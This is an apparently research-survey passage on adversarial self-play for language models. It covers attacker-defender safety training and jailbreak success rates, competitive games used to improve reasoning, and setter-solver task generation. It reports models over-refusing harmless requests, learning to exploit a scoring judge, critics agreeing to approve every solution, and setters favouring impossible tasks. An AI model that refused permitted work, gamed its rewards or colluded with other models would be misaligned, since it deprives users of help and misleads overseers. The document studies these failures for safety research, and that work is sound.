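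In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that the possible equilibria include defenders that always refuse. A game with one harmful and one harmless request shows how this can happen. The table gives the defender's score, and the attacker's score is its negative.

| Defender's strategy | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
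| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 |
| Answer everything | −1 | 1 |
| Refuse only the harmful request | 0 | 1 |

If the attacker always sends the harmful request, a defender that refuses everything scores zero, and so does one that refuses only the harmful request. The attacker can't do better against either defender by switching to the harmless request, so each is part of an equilibrium. Both satisfy the theorem, but only the one that answers the harmless request is useful.

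*MAGIC* (2026) uses a stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give the best reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. This rules out a defender that refuses everything, because refusing the harmless request scores 0 and answering it scores 1. But the stricter definition doesn't change what a model learns unless training includes harmless requests and penalizes refusing them.

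Self-RedTeam's actual training does this, so the objection applies more to the theorem than to the method. Excessive refusal was still a practical problem. Before training, a defender based on Llama 3.1 8B, another open model, answered 98.4 per cent of one set of harmless requests. After training, it answered 93.6 per cent with the private reasoning step, but 52.8 per cent when Liu and colleagues removed that step. They also tested latent adversarial training, an existing defence that alters the numbers inside a model instead of its prompts. It made Llama almost perfectly safe, but reduced the share of harmless requests it answered on another test from 92.4 to 0.4 per cent.

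### When both sides share their weights

La Malfa and colleagues' second objection is that an attacker and defender that share one set of weights come to agree, so the attacks stop challenging the defender. KataGo's self-play had a similar weakness, because both copies had the same blind spot.

In an extreme case, the training signal disappears. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, generates a group of responses and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes zero-sum games in which the same response is scored for both players, so a response that earns 0.6 in one role earns −0.6 in the other. When both scores go into the same group, the average is always zero and their effects on the model cancel out.

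This proof doesn't cover Self-RedTeam, whose attacks and replies are different pieces of text. Liu and colleagues also calculate the averages separately for each role, which they found critical for training one model on opposing rewards. Their results show that a model can learn something useful with shared weights, but they don't show whether separate weights would work better.

La Malfa and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the original model frozen and adds two small sets of trainable weights, one for attacking and one for defending. They tested it on Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters and report that it made the models safer than ordinary self-play did, without weakening their reasoning.

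### Rewards that don't cancel out

AdvGame, a method from Meta, uses separate models for the attacker and defender. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that a model able to write harmful attacks will be unsafe as a defender if someone prompts it the right way. They also reject zero-sum rewards, because an attacker that is rewarded for any bad reply can win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which is easier than tricking it into helping with something harmful and teaches the defender less.

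In AdvGame, the attacker tries to make the defender comply with harmful requests and deflect harmless ones. Deflecting means offering safe, related information instead of the requested answer. The defender tries to deflect harmful requests and comply with harmless ones. A gibberish response neither complies nor deflects, so it doesn't help either side.

The judge compares two replies and chooses the better one, instead of scoring each one. Paulus and colleagues argue that comparisons are more reliable and harder to exploit. In one test, they had the judge score single replies instead. Rewards appeared to improve during training, but the finished model was less safe and less useful, which suggests it had learned to exploit the judge. The comparison judge also never receives the attacker's text, so the attacker can't influence it directly.

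Another of their tests, directly relevant to fixed attackers, compared the usual attacker with one that learned only to write in the right format, not to attack more effectively. The defender trained with the weaker attacker was equally useful but less safe.

Microsoft's AdvGRPO also trains the attacker and defender as separate models. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) first train the attacker alone, then switch between training the two every ten steps. On harmful requests, the defender's reward falls as the attacker's success rises. On harmless requests, which come straight from a dataset, the defender earns a reward for being helpful, so refusing everything is a poor strategy.

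Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their defender with Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, but they copied those methods' scores from Paulus and colleagues. The two papers report different results even for the same untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, one paper reports that the model answers 95.6 per cent and the other 82.4 per cent. It is therefore fairest to compare each trained defender with the untrained model in the same paper's tests. The table shows each figure before and after training.

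| Method | Paper with the results | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | DAN attacks that succeed | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Liu and colleagues | 86.4% → 48.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| Self-RedTeam | Paulus and colleagues | 69.6% → 41.1% | 36.3% → 36.3% | 100% → 98.4% | 82.4% → 82.8% |
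| AdvGame | Paulus and colleagues | 69.6% → 8.5% | 36.3% → 10.3% | 100% → 94.4% | 82.4% → 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 85.9% → 31.7% | 39.3% → 25.7% | 99.2% → 95.6% | 95.6% → 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 85.9% → 21.2% | 39.3% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 88.8% | 95.6% → 93.6% |

AdvGame improved safety the most, though the model trained with it answered slightly fewer harmless requests. That model didn't lose general knowledge, and its score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended chat, rose from 55.5 to 61.3. AdvGRPO's apparent advantage on XSTest doesn't show up in this comparison, since neither method changed the score much. A larger attacker made the AdvGRPO defender safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests.

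AdvGame did less well on Llama 3.1 8B. The share of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded fell from 58.6 to 6.4 per cent, but so did the share of harmless requests that the model answered, from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent. The model trained with Self-RedTeam answered 72.8 per cent in the same test. A version of AdvGame that used GRPO and scored single replies cut successful attacks to 1.5 per cent, but the model then answered 45.6 per cent of the harmless requests. Non-zero-sum rewards and separate models therefore don't reliably prevent excessive refusal.

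Paulus and colleagues also tried attacks that adapt to each defender. One of these, PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt in ordinary language, succeeded on 45.0 per cent of harmful requests against the untrained Qwen model, 37.2 per cent against Self-RedTeam and 7.2 per cent against AdvGame. Another, GCG, which adds strings of characters that are usually meaningless to people, succeeded 25.3 per cent of the time against AdvGame and 23.4 per cent against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame keeps its attacker close to readable text, so its defender rarely trained on such strings. As with worst-case image training, the protection is strongest against the kind of attack the model trained on.

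### What the Microsoft ablations show

Bullwinkel and colleagues removed three parts of AdvGRPO in turn and trained each version with three random seeds. The table shows averages ± standard deviations.

| Version | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | DAN attacks that succeed | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 | 95.6% ± 1.8 |
| Different rewards added together before scaling | 30.4% ± 14.9 | 27.3% ± 4.3 | 96.8% ± 2.1 |
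| Models alternate at every step | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% ± 5.9 | 96.3% ± 1.0 |
| Attacker has no training of its own first | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 | 96.9% ± 1.0 |

The full method was safest on average, but some of the differences are smaller than the variation between seeds. A plausible explanation for the last row is that an untrained attacker rarely succeeds, so the defender resists almost everything from the start and learns little. Removing a model's refusals doesn't solve this, because it makes the model willing to attack but not skilled at it. A Llama model with its refusals removed succeeded on only 14.1 per cent of one set of goals against GPT-4.1, compared with 72.5 per cent for a trained 7-billion-parameter attacker.

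None of these tests kept the attacker fixed throughout or removed the reward for helpfulness. They help show how to run this kind of training, but they don't show whether a live attacker is worth the extra resources or whether the helpfulness reward keeps the defender from refusing everything.

### Keeping the attacks varied

AdvGRPO's attacker gradually settled on a narrow set of ways to frame its requests, even though the defender was learning too. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may explain why their defender remained relatively weak against DAN, whose attacks use different styles. They tried two techniques that encourage less predictable word choices, but an attacker can vary its wording without changing its strategy. One technique increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the main strategy unchanged.

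Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding the attacker for strategies it hasn't used recently, or training it against several different defenders. Wallace and colleagues found support for the second idea with GPT-Red, but only in preliminary runs. Bullwinkel and colleagues also suggest adding outside attacks in many styles to the defender's training. This fixed collection could cover styles that the live attacker has stopped using, while the live attacker keeps looking for new weaknesses.

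## Does competition make language models reason better?

A defender that practises against an attacker gets better at resisting attacks. Some researchers go further and claim that playing simple games against itself also makes a language model better at mathematics, even though this training includes no mathematics. Several experiments have found such gains, but most compare a changing opponent with a frozen one, or learning by playing with learning by imitating play. Neither comparison shows whether the gains depend on competition.

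### One model on both sides of the board

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu et al., 2025) trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game. Kuhn poker has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player stakes a chip, receives one card and may bet another chip. A player who holds the jack and faces a bet should fold, because folding loses one chip and calling loses two. In the negotiation game, the players trade resources such as wood and gold, and one player's win is the other's loss.

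A single model plays both sides. A prompt assigns its role, and the model writes out its reasoning before each move. The reward comes only at the end of the game, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

Moving first is an advantage in noughts and crosses, so a win isn't always a sign of good play. To correct for this, Liu and colleagues keep a running average of results, b, for each role in each game:

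b ← αb + (1 − α)R

A = R − b

R is the role's latest result and A is the signal used in training. Training makes the model's reasoning and moves in that game more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Since α is 0.95, each new game contributes 5 per cent of the average. Suppose the average is 0.3 for the first player and −0.3 for the second. A win then gives a signal of 0.7 to the first player and 1.3 to the second, whose signal is larger because winning from that position is harder. A single average over both roles would always be zero, so it would not correct for the first player's advantage.

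Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from around 2,000 characters to almost none within about 200 training steps, and it gave bare answers such as "bet". Its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 per cent. The same games with the same incentives could therefore help or harm the model, depending on how the training handled the two roles.

Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table shows average scores.

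| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation on average for every model. Training on Kuhn poker alone, a game with three cards, brought Qwen3-4B-Base to a score of 43.4. But the gains were large only for the three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Llama and the DeepSeek model, which had already had more training, gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. A base model may benefit simply from practice at writing out its reasoning and marking a final answer, which both the games and the tests require.

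Liu and colleagues think that the models learned more than this. They had GPT-4.1 look for reasoning patterns in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models split a problem into cases in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of solutions. They calculated expected values in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of solutions, which would make sense if few of the problems called for it. These figures are consistent with habits carrying over from games to mathematics. However, a model that had only learned to reason at greater length, whatever the cause, would probably also split more problems into cases.

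### Live and frozen opponents

Comparing self-play with imitation can't show what the opponent contributes, because the two methods differ in too many other ways. The imitating model never plays, and it learns only from another model's successful games. Liu and colleagues therefore also trained models against frozen opponents. One opponent moved at random, and the others were two existing language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite.

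Training against the random player collapsed. Training against frozen language models produced some early improvement, but it levelled off below what self-play achieved. Against Gemini, the model's win rate rose from zero at step 16 to 37.5 per cent at step 128 and 62.5 per cent at step 384. The self-play model won between 50 and 53 per cent of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier.

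Liu and colleagues interpret the rising win rate against Gemini as exploitation of a fixed opponent, and the steady win rate against a recent copy as continued learning. The win rates can't establish either, because a model would also win more often against Gemini if it were learning to play well, and would still win half its games against a recent copy if it had stopped learning. The benchmark scores are better evidence, and they are higher after training against the live opponent.

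*MARSHAL* reports a similar comparison within games. A model trained on noughts and crosses against a fixed expert became better at that game than a self-play model, but worse at Connect Four, a larger game of the same kind. Its Connect Four score fell from 30.65 to 20.35 when moving first and from 14.85 to 5.65 when moving second. A model trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed expert scored zero on a larger poker game and on every game that wasn't a form of poker. The paper doesn't report how these models did on mathematics.

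Both studies support training against an opponent that changes. Neither tested a version of the same game in which the players shared a reward, and Liu and colleagues leave cooperative games to future work. They also mention earlier research in which training a single agent on visual-spatial games improved its mathematics. If that result holds up, training on games can help even without an opponent.

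### Smaller gains in later tests

Rewarding only wins and losses has an obvious weakness. A model can win at poker by remembering that a king beats a queen, which is no help with algebra. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to reward reasoning that would also be useful elsewhere. They kept SPIRAL's three games and changed the training signal to

A′ = φA + βψ

where A is SPIRAL's signal. GPT-4 reads the reasoning from a game and gives two scores. The first, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the reasoning uses general ideas, such as listing cases or calculating expected values. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the reasoning deepens and adapts over the game. The researchers set β to 0.2. If a win has A = 0.7, φ = 0.5 and ψ = 1, the new signal is 0.35 + 0.2 = 0.55.

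The model learns to prefer general reasoning only to the extent that such reasoning wins or earns a good ψ. When the model loses, A is negative, so a high φ makes the penalty larger. The model is therefore penalised heavily for a lost game full of expected-value calculations, but perhaps hardly at all for one full of poker lore.

Feng and colleagues also re-ran SPIRAL with its official code on Qwen3-4B-Base. In their results, the average score on the eight benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used was 33.1 before training, 37.5 after SPIRAL and 43.3 after STRATAGEM. SPIRAL's gain was about 4.4 points, compared with 10.5 in the original paper. About half of the gain in the re-run came from one mathematics benchmark, Minerva, where the score rose from 24.3 to 42.3. On AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems, the score fell from 50 to 45.

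The smaller gain doesn't refute the original result, because the new run used much less computing power. It took about 30 processor-hours on A100s, while the original used eight faster H100s for about 25 hours, or 200 processor-hours. The new tests were also noisier, since their scores move in steps of one whole problem, whereas Liu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each problem on the three smallest benchmarks. STRATAGEM's score on AIME24 doubled from 10 to 20 per cent because it solved six of the 30 problems instead of three.

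On HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, the model's score rose from 67.9 to 77.4 per cent after SPIRAL, and STRATAGEM added only half a point. Feng and colleagues therefore confirmed that playing these games can help with an unrelated task. Their improvement over SPIRAL came from GPT-4's judgements and isn't evidence for competition, because both methods use the same rival and the same games. No version used those judgements without the game results, so we can't tell how much winning and losing still mattered.

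### Training with rivals and with partners

*MARSHAL* comes closer to comparing competition with cooperation. It trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, and another copy on all three. It also tested a model trained with SPIRAL.

All the models were tested on seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge under three arrangements: the model working alone, copies of it arguing for different answers in a debate, and copies working together in a system called AutoGen.

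| Training | Players' incentives | Alone | Debate | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.74 | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| SPIRAL | Opposed | 63.75 | 73.41 | 80.05 |
| Noughts and crosses | Opposed | 63.54 | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| Kuhn poker | Opposed | 61.38 | 74.54 | 81.54 |
| Hanabi | Shared | 62.05 | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| All three games | Both kinds | 62.79 | 75.96 | 82.15 |

Hanabi improved the model in all three arrangements, so training with a partner can also help with reasoning. When the models worked alone, Hanabi's gain fell between those of the two competitive games. The gain from noughts and crosses was 1.5 points larger, but that gap depends on one benchmark, AMC, where the noughts-and-crosses model solved 31 of 40 problems and the Hanabi model solved 26. Without AMC, the Hanabi model would have been slightly ahead.

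The researchers conclude that competitive training helps most in debate and cooperative training in teamwork. The debate scores fit this conclusion, but the AutoGen scores fit it poorly, because the Kuhn poker model did exactly as well as the Hanabi model. The model trained on all three games had the best average in both group arrangements. The cause could be the mixture of incentives or just the greater variety of games.

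Some of the gains in groups may also come from better conversation rather than better reasoning. The researchers classified the causes of the debating models' failures on a set of difficult science questions. After training on all three games, failures in which the copies ignored each other or wandered off the task fell by 11.5 per cent, more than failures such as bad formatting or repetition did.

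These results suggest that the incentive matters less than one might expect, but they aren't conclusive. Hanabi differs from noughts and crosses in its rules, length and hidden information. It also gives a reward for each correct card, while noughts and crosses gives one only at the end. A fair comparison would change only who gets the points.

### When the players also mark the answers

Unlike games, many reasoning tasks have no rules that decide a winner, and opposed rewards may have a different use in them. In *CoMAS*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained groups of language models on mathematics, coding and science questions without giving them the correct answers.

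One model proposes a solution, another looks for mistakes in it, and a third reads both and gives a score s of 1, 2 or 3. A 3 means that the solution is correct and the criticism is unhelpful, while a 1 means that the criticism has exposed a fatal mistake. The rewards are

solver: (s − 1)/2  critic: (3 − s)/2

A score of 3 gives the solver 1 and the critic 0, a score of 2 gives each a half, and a score of 1 gives the solver 0 and the critic 1. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the solver and the critic are rivals. The scorer is rewarded only for using the right format, regardless of who wins. The models take turns at all three jobs.

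The main experiment used four copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Training raised the average score of a model working alone on seven benchmarks from 54.2 to 55.7. MAPoRL, which trains models through debate and uses a verifier to check their answers, reached 55.2. Training without correct answers did about as well as training with them, but both gains were small. The gains were larger when the models worked together in AutoGen, where accuracy on one set of school mathematics problems rose from 52.6 to 72.4 per cent. But one untrained model working alone scored 84 per cent on those problems, so most of this improvement came from fixing poor collaboration.

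Xue and colleagues then removed parts of the scheme, using two models instead of four. One version had no critic, and the models judged solutions directly. They became stricter during training, and the rewards fell. Another version had no separate scorer. Critics voted on whether a solution was right, the solver's reward was the share of votes in favour, and each critic earned a reward for agreeing with the others. Both versions ended up worse than the untrained model.

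In the version without a scorer, the critics learned to approve every solution, because they could get the most reward that way without reading any of them. Suppose two critics each judge a solution correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time. If both approve everything, they always agree, and the solver also gets its full reward. In the full scheme, a critic does not benefit from approving everything, because it gets no reward when a solution gets a 3.

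This is good evidence that rewarding models for agreement is dangerous when nobody checks the answers. It is weaker evidence for competition, because both versions removed more than the rivalry. One also removed the written criticism, and the other replaced a neutral scorer with a reward for agreement. Xue and colleagues didn't test a version that kept the critic and the scorer but rewarded the critic for accuracy. A verifier with the correct answers would also have stopped the critics from approving everything, without any competition.

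Xue and colleagues also take the fact that rewards in the full scheme stayed close to 0.5 as a sign of stable training. But the solver's and critic's rewards add up to 1 by definition, so their average would be 0.5 even if the models were learning nothing. Variety among the models may have mattered too, since pairing Qwen with a Llama model worked better than pairing two copies of Qwen.

### Removing only the rival

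*Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* is a small single-author preprint by Miseong Kim. It compares a student model rewarded for legal arguments that survive an adversary's attacks with one trained the same way but without the adversary. A program checks the student's and the adversary's citations, so neither can win by inventing a case.

In the judge model's blinded comparisons, the competitive model won 28, lost 29 and tied nine. With a stronger adversary, it won 32, lost 32 and tied two. On the main reasoning measure, the competitive model was ahead by less than 0.01 in both pairs of runs, and neither difference was statistically significant.

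In an early test on 18 cases, the competitive model seemed to keep 29 per cent more of its score under attack than the control. When Kim extended the test to 29 cases, the advantage disappeared. The control was very slightly ahead, with 28 of the cases tied.

The final test was also too small to rule out a useful advantage, or a disadvantage, from competition. With 28 wins in 57 decided comparisons, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true win rate runs from about 36 to 62 per cent.

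The reward had a more serious flaw. It measured how many of the authorities in a model answer the student had cited, and how well those citations stood up to the adversary. But a good opposing lawyer cites law that supports the other side, and those authorities aren't in the model answer. The adversary's attacks therefore had almost no effect on the reward, which mostly measured how many of the right authorities the student had found. The two runs may have been training on nearly the same signal, which would explain why so many cases tied. Kim discovered this and switched to blinded comparisons for the final judgement, but that couldn't supply the signal missing from training. The result counts against this reward more than against competition in general.

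The preprint cites a companion study of coding, *Compete then Collaborate* (Kim, 2026), as support. Kim ranked four leading AI models by how many programming problems they solved, then used solutions from three of them to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Learning to imitate the solutions lowered the small model's score on 68 unseen competition problems from 5.9 to 2.9 per cent. Reinforcement learning that rewarded it for passing tests raised the score to a peak of 8.8 per cent, but it fell to 7.4 per cent by the end.

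Imitation reduced the number of problems the small model solved from four to two, while reinforcement learning raised it from four to six before it fell to five. These numbers are too small to show much about the size of either effect. The study also doesn't test the effect of competition. The "competition" in its title refers only to ranking the teachers, and every version of the training includes that ranking. Kim has better evidence for preferring practice with exact tests to imitation. Imitation also lowered the DeepSeek model's scores in SPIRAL, which suggests that it is a poor way to improve a model that is already good at the task.

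### Difficulty, exact results or rivalry

Clear wins and losses may explain why self-play beats imitation, since the model finds out whether its own choices worked. They can't explain why training against an opponent that keeps learning works better than training against a fixed one, because a game against Gemini ends in a win or a loss just as clearly as a game against a copy of the model.

Rising difficulty is a better explanation, with one qualification. If a model wins a share p of its games and there are no draws, the variance of its reward is 4p(1 − p). This is zero when the model always loses, so it had almost nothing to learn from its first games against Gemini. At a win rate of 62.5 per cent, the variance is 0.94, close to the maximum of 1 that self-play provides. The later games against Gemini were still close, yet progress levelled off, which suggests that the model had run out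 of new situations rather than hard games. A learning opponent keeps presenting new problems instead of repeating the same kinds of mistake, as a frozen one does.

A learning partner also provides novelty, which may be why Hanabi helped. A model that writes tasks for another model to solve can too. If novelty is what matters, a rival is one convenient source among several.

Rivalry is more clearly useful when models have to judge themselves, because it removes the incentive to approve everything. It doesn't have this benefit in noughts and crosses, where the rules decide the winner. The evidence so far gives little reason to think that hostility itself causes the reasoning gains from games, though no experiment has tested this well enough to rule it out.

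A better test could train two groups of models on SPIRAL's negotiation game, one with opposed rewards and the other with a shared reward, and then give both the same mathematics tests. The rules, compute and number of games would be the same for both groups. Liao and colleagues varied the rewards in this way, but they tested their models only on negotiation. The new test would also need several training runs for each type of reward and far more than 40 problems, since five answers on AMC were enough to change which of two games ranked higher in *MARSHAL*.

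## Should the maker of tasks or tests oppose the solver?

When one model is trained to set tasks for another, rewarding the setter only for the solver's failures works badly because it favours impossible tasks. Setters do better when something else first checks that a task is valid. With that check in place, rewarding the setter for the solver's failures seems to add surprisingly little.

### Three ways to pay a setter

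Let p be the chance that the solver succeeds at a task. A task setter whose reward is 1 − p earns the most when p = 0, so it does best by setting impossible tasks, such as a question with a wrong answer key. The solver learns nothing from these tasks.

A setter that earns p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate, opposes the solver only when p is above 0.5. The reward peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to 0 when p is 0 or 1, so the setter gains by making tasks harder if the solver usually succeeds and easier if it usually fails.

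The reward also favours tasks that suit GRPO, the training algorithm most of these systems use. GRPO provides no learning signal when the attempts at a task all succeed or all fail. With eight attempts, this happens less than 1 per cent of the time when the solver's success rate p is 0.5, but 43 per cent of the time when p is 0.1.

A third reward is regret, the gap between the best score anyone could get on a task and the learner's score. Nobody knows the best possible score, so PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, uses its second solver's score instead. Here are the three rewards for four mazes:

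| Maze | Learner succeeds | Second solver succeeds | 1 − p | p(1 − p) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 0% | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Moderate | 50% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Empty room | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only regret distinguishes the hard maze from the one with no exit. But a learner that never reaches the exit of the hard maze may not learn from it either, and in that case the maze should score zero, as it does under p(1 − p).

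### How well PAIRED worked

Dennis and colleagues trained agents to find a goal in a grid while seeing only the squares nearby. They compared PAIRED with random wall placement and with a minimax setter, which earned the negative of the learner's score. They tested the agents on layouts none had trained on. Agents from all three methods could handle some of the simpler layouts. On the hardest mazes, which people had designed, only PAIRED's agents had much success in reaching the goal, and even they often failed.

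In a second test, the setter pushed a simulated hopping robot. The minimax setter drove the robot's score as low as possible, and the resulting controller did poorly when the researchers changed the robot's mass and the friction. PAIRED's controller was more robust, because its setter earned no reward for pushes that the second solver couldn't withstand either.

The theory behind PAIRED assumes that the setter, the learner and the second solver reach an equilibrium, where the learner's largest regret on any task is as small as possible. In practice the second solver is still learning too, so it may fail at a maze that a better agent could solve, and the setter then has no reason to propose that maze. Luck causes the opposite error, because PAIRED compares the second solver's best result from several attempts with the learner's average. If the task is to guess a coin toss, the best attempt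 will probably score 1 and the average will be about 0.5, so the estimated regret is about 0.5 on a task that nobody can learn. A setter rewarded with p(1 − p) would also get a high reward for this task.

Later researchers questioned whether a trained setter was needed. In 2021 Minqi Jiang and colleagues generated mazes at random, kept those with high estimated regret, and trained agents on them repeatedly. These agents did better than PAIRED's on unfamiliar mazes. In 2024 Michael Beukman and colleagues pointed out that regret can stay high on tasks where the learner can't improve, for instance because it lacks some information. A setter that seeks the highest regret then keeps choosing those tasks, and the learner misses others it could learn from.

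Also in 2024, Alexander Rutherford and colleagues found that the regret estimates in newer methods correlated with the learner's success rate rather than its regret, so much of the training went on tasks the learner had already mastered. They got better results in several environments by choosing random tasks with a high p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This is good evidence for choosing tasks of middling difficulty. It is also evidence against the need for an adversary, since their method has no setter to reward.

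### Search questions with a check on correctness

A random maze is easy to generate, but random text is rarely a sensible question, so researchers who train language models usually need a setter. In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained one model to both write and answer questions that require a search engine. The setter starts with an answer, such as a person's name, searches for facts about it, and writes a question that leads to it. The solver gets several attempts, and the setter's reward is 1 minus the share that succeed.

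This reward favours impossible tasks, so Lu and colleagues filter the questions first. They remove any that are very short or contain the answer. They then give the solver the documents the setter found and ask it to answer without searching. If it can't, they leave the question out of training. Both roles benefit when the solver passes this check, and they compete only over whether it can find the answer without being given the documents.

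The check has a loophole. Suppose the setter has read five biographies and asks which person was born first. Someone who has only those five biographies can answer easily, but someone searching the whole encyclopedia cannot tell which five people the question means. The researchers therefore mix unrelated documents into the check, so that a question passes only if it is specific enough to identify its answer among other material.

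They tested the check on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with seven question-answering benchmarks. Three mostly need one fact and four need several facts combined.

| Training | Single-fact questions | Multi-fact questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| Self-play without the check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Check with the setter's documents only | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Check with four unrelated documents added | 60.0 | 41.6 |
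| Check with seven unrelated documents added | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Without the check that removed bad questions, self-play barely improved the model. Too many unrelated documents made the check worse.

Letting the setter keep learning also helped. The average over seven benchmarks rose from 41.5 to 49.5 with full self-play, but only to 44.2 when the setter stayed fixed. Against the fixed setter, the solver was soon right about 90 per cent of the time, and its scores on two benchmarks later began to fall. But a fixed setter also stops improving at searching and at writing valid questions, so the comparison doesn't show that the setter must be rewarded when the solver fails.

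### Removing the reward for the solver's failures

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested that incentive separately. A single 32-billion-parameter model damages a real software project, then repairs it. As setter, it removes code or reverses an old change, and weakens the project's tests so they no longer catch the damage. As solver, it sees the tests that the setter removed and has to make them pass again. Some failed repairs become new bugs for the solver to fix.

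Each bug must pass several checks. The original project has to pass its tests, the damaged one has to fail some of them, and every file that the setter changed has to contribute to the failure. The solver then makes about eight attempts. If a share s of them succeed, the setter earns

−1 if the bug fails the checks
−0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1
1 − 1.8s otherwise

The setter gets a reward of 0.775 when the solver succeeds in one of eight attempts, and 0.1 when it succeeds in four. This favors tasks that the solver fails often but not always.

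During training, the model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems, and 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It consistently scored higher than a model trained on problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. Training only on bugs saved from earlier self-play gave worse results than full self-play.

The researchers then gave the setter a reward of 1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any that didn't, regardless of what the solver did. The final model was almost as good, even though the setter gained nothing when the solver failed. The setter still changed during training because it shared its weights with the solver. This is one of the cleanest tests of opposition in any language task because it removed only the incentive to oppose the solver. Measurement noise was around two points, so the test could have missed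 a small benefit.

Wei and colleagues suggest that the solver's success rate is too noisy a signal to teach the setter much. The arithmetic supports this. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the setter's average reward for a valid bug after eight attempts is

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

This peaks at 0.37 when p is about 0.26. It is still 0.34 at p = 0.2 and 0.31 at p = 0.35, so the setter gains little by aiming for that exact p. The instructions for making bugs had a clearer effect. When the prompt only asked for a bug, the setter tended to change a single line, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned less than it did from large removals.

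Wei and colleagues also explain why more competition could make matters worse. A clever setter could write code that fails at random with exactly the probability that maximizes its reward, then scramble the project so that nobody can find the fault. It would keep earning that reward however good the solver became. A less clever setter could find a single source of difficulty, such as multiplying ever longer numbers, and adjust it forever. The setter's best strategy is then useless to the solver, unlike in a two-player zero-sum game, where the designer wants the players to learn the best strategies. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend basing tasks on varied real projects and keeping the setter close to its original instructions.

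### Which safeguard prevents collapse

Self-play between a setter and a solver sometimes breaks down completely. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared two possible safeguards, a better reward and a stricter filter. The setter writes a short Python program with an input, and the solver predicts the output. The filter runs each program twice and admits it only if it works and gives the same output both times.

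In every version, the setter earns 1 minus the solver's accuracy, measured against either the program's true output or the output the setter claims. The solver's reward also has two versions. In one, the solver earns reward for matching the true output. In the other, it gives 16 answers, and each earns the share of the 16 that agree with it, so 16 identical wrong answers all earn the maximum.

The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language where every valid program outputs exactly one whole number. The table shows the solver's final accuracy. Before training, its accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the tiny language.

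| Setter's reference | Solver's reward | Python, filter | Python, no filter | Tiny language, filter | Tiny language, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Setter's claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.007 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Setter's claim | True output | not tested | 0.006 | not tested | 0.58 |

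Every version learned with the filter, but every Python version collapsed without it, including those that rewarded only true answers. The setter had begun to write programs whose output depended on chance or on how the computer displays decimals, and the solver learns nothing from a true answer to such a program. The tiny language can't produce ambiguous programs, so a solver rewarded for true answers in that language stayed near its starting level without a filter. The filter matters because it guarantees a definite answer, which some environments already provide.

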